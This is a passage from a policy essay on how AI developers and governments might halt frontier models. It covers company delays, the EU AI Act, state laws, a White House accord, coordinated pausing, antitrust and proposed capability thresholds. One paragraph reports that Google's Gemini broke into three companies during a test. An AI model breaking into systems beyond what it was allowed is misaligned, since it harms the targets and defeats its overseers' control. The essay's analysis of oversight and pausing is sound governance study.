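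Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Part of the rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding them. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay a month earlier. The rise is therefore little evidence of how investors valued the delay, except that they weren't alarmed by it.

Competition had a more visible effect on what the companies were willing to do alone. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. Ten days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) describes as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI after the launch of Astra. The release was not necessarily hypocritical, since Anthropic had presumably finished training the model before the essay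 appeared, and a company can slow its future training while selling what it has already built. But it suggests that the call for restraint did not yet extend to a model that was ready to release.

In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't adopt them. Zvi reads the whole document as saying that Anthropic would let evaluators in on its own initiative but would slow down only if the industry did. He also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A prospectus has to warn investors about anything that might reduce profits, so its tone is a poor guide to what managers will do. When Anthropic filed the prospectus, it had already decided on a delay that no rival had promised to match.

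Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, offers an explanation that fits both facts. He thinks Chinese developers had begun to fall behind, and OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's delay slowed Anthropic. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks and keep its position, and the delay would be evidence that race pressure had eased, not that Anthropic had resisted it. Dearnaley is guessing about private information, but his explanation matches the models in which a company holds back once it sees its rival doing the same.

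Google is the clearest example of a developer that carried on. On 18 September, it disclosed that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it. Twelve days later, and two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new leading model. The launch wasn't reckless, since Google restricted early access, and it may have fixed the fault over the summer. But it had the same kind of incident as OpenAI and Anthropic and doesn't seem to have announced a comparable halt.

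The two companies that did halt also made different choices about raising money. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing AI safety, though Yeni Şafak reports that the company also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Anthropic did go public, raising $81 billion on 19 November. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, criticized Anthropic in comments to CBS News for seeking investors' money to make AI more autonomous while admitting that safety might not keep up. The money could also help Anthropic afford a halt. But shareholders who have paid for growth will expect it, and they can sell their shares if a six-week delay becomes a six-month one.

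All this evidence comes from halts that the companies chose to announce or could not hide. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic or Google knows how often a researcher there raised a similar concern in 2026 and the work continued. We would need to know about those cases to judge how strong the pressure was, just as we would need to know about the shuttle flights that landed safely.

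## Limits set by governments or agreed between companies

A company that writes its own stop condition also judges whether the trigger has occurred and when work can resume. Governments can take over some of these decisions. They can require a company to set a limit for itself, set the limit themselves, or order a halt. A government may have one of these powers without the others.

If a government can only require the maker of the coding agent to publish a limit on serious incidents, the company could choose fifty instead of five. If officials set the limit at five, the company might still keep the agent running after the sixth incident and pay a fine. If officials can order a halt, they can withdraw the agent even if nobody set a limit in advance. With Covid vaccines, the FDA both set the limit and could keep a product off the market.

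### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a duty to stop than any American law on frontier models. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, but the Act doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

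The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, requires companies that sign it to define their own risk acceptance criteria in advance, normally as measurable levels of capability with a safety margin. If a model's risk is not acceptable by those criteria, the company must not continue developing, releasing or using it until it has reduced the risk.

This is a real duty to stop, but the company chooses the criteria and judges whether its model meets them. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed must still obey the Act, but can try to show by other means that it has reduced the risk enough.

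Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, the maximum is $1.8 billion, so one such fine wouldn't change the decision of the firm in the earlier example, which gained $9 billion by ignoring its trigger. The power to restrict or withdraw a model covers only the European market, so a developer could comply and still use the model in its American offices to build the next one.

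### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous and the safeguards they will apply. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law sets no limits of its own and gives no official the power to stop a training run or withdraw a model.

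The law does make some promises enforceable, because a developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. If the maker of the coding agent were large enough and wrote its five-incident limit into the framework, it could break the law by continuing after the sixth. But $1 million is a small sum for these companies. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

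Companies can leave their more ambitious promises out of the framework they write for the California law, and the penalty probably doesn't apply to promises that appear only in another document. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he worries that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

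New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same approach. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the changes that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing removed that ban. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar ban, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

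### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole arrangement.

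The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", does not require companies to halt. The closest it comes is a promise to remedy any issues that these checks identify, which a company can often do while the model stays on sale. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. It also has no deadlines and no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article.

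In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. If a company already had a stop condition, the outside auditors could check whether its alarms and shutdown procedures worked, but the accord doesn't require the company to have one.

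The administration's earlier effort, a review of frontier models before their release, was also voluntary for developers. An executive order set it up in June, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes. The government still got Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended that same month. American officials can evidently halt a model, but without a published limit, developers can't predict when they will.

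### When the government is the user

Governments also deploy AI themselves, and they can halt their own systems without regulating anyone. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum, M-25-21, on how federal agencies should use AI. It defines a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. For these uses, agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't meet these minimums.

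This stop condition has a clear consequence, but its trigger is a missing safeguard rather than a failure, so an agency could follow every practice and still run a system that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. The memorandum also allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must keep a record of the waiver and report it to the budget office. This procedure is better than the one NASA had for the O-rings, because officials outside the agency learn of each waiver.

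It is hard to tell whether the rule has ended any use of AI. Agencies publish lists of their AI uses, including retired ones, but an agency may retire a system for other reasons, such as an expired contract or a better replacement. Under an earlier version of the rule, the Biden administration told agencies to stop using non-compliant systems by December 2024, but the budget office then granted extensions of up to a year for many of those systems. The 2025 memorandum also exempts national security systems, where officials are most likely to worry about falling behind another country.

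### How California stopped Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has already used its power to halt an automated system. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, with immediate effect.

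State regulations allowed the DMV to do this if it found the cars unsafe for public use, or if the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV cited both grounds. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise denied this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and hadn't pointed out the dragging.

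Cruise had not exceeded any accident limit set by the DMV, and one crash started by a human driver would be weak evidence of a high accident rate. The complaint about the video didn't depend on an accident rate. It may have been the more serious complaint, because a regulator can't rely on any of the data a company supplies once it suspects the company of hiding something. An AI developer could likewise include misleading incident reports among its stop conditions.

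The DMV set no end date for the suspension but told Cruise what it would have to do to apply for its permits again. Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days later and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software. It never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco throughout this period.

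Officials could act within weeks because Cruise needed a permit to be on the road. An AI developer in California needs no permit to train or release a model, so the state has no permit to suspend. Cruise's fate also gives other companies a reason to fear a halt, and perhaps to conceal an incident that might cause one. Regulators can reduce that fear by making clear how a company can restart, but they also have to punish concealment more heavily than the accident itself.

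### Coordinated pausing

Companies could also agree to stop together. Alaga and Schuett worked out such a scheme at GovAI in 2023, in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, and other developers are told and do the same. Everyone also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing research that would help others build such models. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

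Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the first, every pause is voluntary and public pressure is the only penalty for carrying on. In the second, developers agree beforehand to pause under stated conditions, perhaps in a contract that makes them liable if they don't. In the third, one auditor tests every developer's models, and they all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

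A voluntary agreement between companies adds little to the promises they have already made. A contract lets the other companies sue one that breaks its promise, but they may not want to, because they may prefer to break it as well. With a common auditor, developers don't have to trust each other's tests or reveal their models to a rival. Only a limit set by law binds a company that would rather not join.

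A shared trigger also makes false stops more disruptive. Suppose an auditor tests one safe model from each of five developers, and each model has an independent 5% chance of failing by mistake. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, and that one failure would halt all five companies. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold, but they warn that one set too high could let a dangerous model through, and they don't specify a level. They also don't define a "similar" model, so a company would have an incentive to argue that its model was different from the one that failed.

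They suggest that developers make preparing for a pause part of their ordinary planning. A company can line up other projects for the computers that a halted training run would leave idle, and avoid promising customers a release date. Both steps would make a pause cheaper, so the company would be more likely to go through with it.

### Antitrust law and verification

In the United States, competitors who agree to withhold a product risk breaking antitrust law, which is meant to prevent roughly this kind of agreement. A good motive may not protect them. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society had banned its engineers from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that the society couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A joint pause would differ in being temporary and responding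 to a specific test result. But companies would be relying on a judge to accept that these differences matter, and customers who lost a service could sue.

Alaga and Schuett think an independent third party could avoid some of the antitrust problem. If an auditor tells each developer that a dangerous ability has appeared, the developers don't have to discuss their plans with each other. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). By November, lawyers were publishing advice such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Congress could exempt safety pauses from antitrust law. A law that required the pauses would also largely remove the problem, because companies would be obeying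 the government instead of an agreement with their rivals.

Verification would remain difficult even then. Anyone can see that a company has taken a model off the market, but a training run inside its data centre is much harder to observe. In the earlier example of two firms that reach the same trigger, a joint halt held only if each could detect cheating by the other within about four and a half weeks. Alaga and Schuett suggest a whistleblower programme, or an outside body with the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. Embedded evaluators could also confirm a pause if the company couldn't block their statement.

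### A standards body that the companies run

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could take on some of this work. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

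A report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, relays more of The Information's account of the joint safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The body is supposed to turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards. The founders were still discussing whether it would test models itself or only write the standards. People involved in the plan doubted that the US government's AI standards centre had the skills and money to test the most advanced models.

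Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies modelled the planned body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, can fine or expel a firm. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Without a similar law, an AI body could expel a company that ignored a stop condition, but the company could keep selling its models.

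### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, in the essay that announced the delay of Anthropic's next model, Amodei outlined a possible federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News both summarise its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and they report serious incidents.
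2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for work on safety. An agency can extend the wait.
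5. Regulators can block a model that passes a capability threshold unless its safety and security have improved to match.

This would give the government all the powers that the state laws and the accord leave out. An agency would set the thresholds and could order a halt, including to training. Anthropic had already asked in June for mandatory tests and for government authority to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes how the June plan would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no company could choose a lenient one.

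Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power, but the November essay leaves the numbers to a qualified agency. Until the agency sets them, nobody can say whether the law would have stopped any model that exists today.

The waiting period is more definite, and its effect depends on how useful the new model is for research. Suppose the new model would let a company do research r times as fast as the old one. If the company has to wait d days before using it, and the next model takes longer than that to build, the wait delays the next model by

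d × (1 − 1/r)

days, because the company can keep working with the old model in the meantime. If the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays its successor by only 20 to 30 days. If it makes research three times as fast, the delay is 40 to 60 days. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI is speeding up its own development most, which is when Amodei wants a brake.

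A company could avoid the wait if the law doesn't define "much more capable" carefully. Suppose the law requires a wait when a model scores 10 points higher on some index. A company that improved its models by 4 points at a time would never have to wait, even after gaining 12 points in three steps. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait. The law would also have to specify which findings justify extending the wait.

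### OpenAI's shared thresholds

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes its two principles. The first would limit how far AI can exceed human abilities, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

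OpenAI's proposal for common standards builds on an essay of 22 November by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI gave race pressure as a reason for the standards. In September it had paused training and testing of its best models, which put it at some competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing.

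To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The text is cut into pieces, usually words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability, p, to the piece that actually comes next. The formula is

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

If the model gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity has an advantage over METR's tasks because a model can eventually succeed at all of the tasks, but it won't run out of text to predict.

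But companies divide text into pieces differently, which changes the result. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 pieces and gives each correct piece a probability of 10%. Another divides the same passage into 200 pieces and gives each correct piece about 32%. Both give the whole passage a probability of 10^−100, so they predict it equally well, yet the first has a perplexity of 10 and the second about 3.2. Companies could solve this by measuring the result per letter on a shared text that none of them had trained on.

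Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between developers. It also doesn't reflect improvements from letting a model reason step by step, so a model could become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures to help create a common measure, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them. These points come from InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch.

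OpenAI didn't give a value for the first threshold or define what would count as good enough monitoring. It also left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's concession that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Amodei's proposal describes an authority but lacks the kind of measure OpenAI describes.

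| Rule or proposal | Who sets the limit | Can a government order a halt? | Does it cover training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The company | Yes, on the European market | Yes, for companies that signed the code |
| California and New York laws | The company | No | Only if the company's framework does |
| White House accord | Nobody | No | Monitoring only |
| Amodei's proposal | A government agency | Yes | Yes |
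| OpenAI's proposal | Shared standards, authors not named | Left open | Yes |

### Who gains from the rules

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. AI Central argues that the White House accord asks only for teams and committees that the signatories already have. The accord allows for Congress to make it law later, and smaller developers would then have to pay to set up the same teams and committees. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way of keeping competitors out.

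The companies' positions on state law give this objection some support. California, New York and Illinois are all legislating on frontier AI, so a developer might understandably prefer one national rule. But a federal law that overrides state laws (preemption) could also replace stronger rules with weaker ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an OpenAI proposal from earlier that year specified preemption in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would do the assessing.

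Anthropic has been inconsistent on preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. In June it accepted preemption only if the federal rules were at least as strict. But TechCrunch, as cited by Diario TI, reported that a draft bill from the company, which became known in October, would have overridden state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the company's lobbying pointed towards minimal oversight, regardless of what its essays proposed.

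Regulatory capture is a bigger worry with paperwork requirements than with a duty to stop. A large company can easily afford another committee, but a halt at a capability threshold affects whichever company reaches it first, usually one of the leaders. Leaders could still benefit if the law defined "adequate safeguards" as whatever they already used, but it would be better to have someone else write the definition than to have no limit.

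Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. Zvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that tests and audits will have any force unless the law specifies what happens when a model fails. He also thinks a company could meet a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would have to define "too powerful", which raises the same problem of choosing a threshold.

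### Rivals abroad, and governments in the race

A national limit doesn't bind developers in other countries. Amodei estimates that American models are at times 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a waiting period would shorten that lead. If the wait delayed each generation by 25 days and American companies built two generations a year, they would lose 50 days a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would last more than three years, even if Chinese developers didn't slow down. If AI made research three times as fast, the loss would be about 100 days a year and the lead would be gone in less than two years. This calculation overstates the loss, because a developer that learns by imitating the leaders also slows down when they do.

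Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers as well. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes his plan to combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft. These measures could protect the American lead, but they make a joint limit harder to negotiate. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) notes that China already suspects that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up. In September the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. It may help each learn what has gone wrong in the other, but it doesn't commit either to halting anything.

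The government that would enforce a limit may itself want to continue. On the day Trump signed the accord, he repeated his support for rapidly building more data centres, according to The Tribune's *Trump, tech giants sign self-policing AI pledge*. He then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and ensure that America "continues to lead the World", as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, but officials charged with keeping America in the lead would find it hard to recommend that the leading American company halt.

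An agency can sometimes resist pressure from its own government, as the FDA did over its two-month condition in 2020. An agency that set AI thresholds would find this easier if it published them well before any model came close to them and had to explain every waiver. It would also have to apply them equally to all companies. If officials act against only one company, as they did with Fable 5, that company's managers may suspect the officials of choosing the winner of the race.
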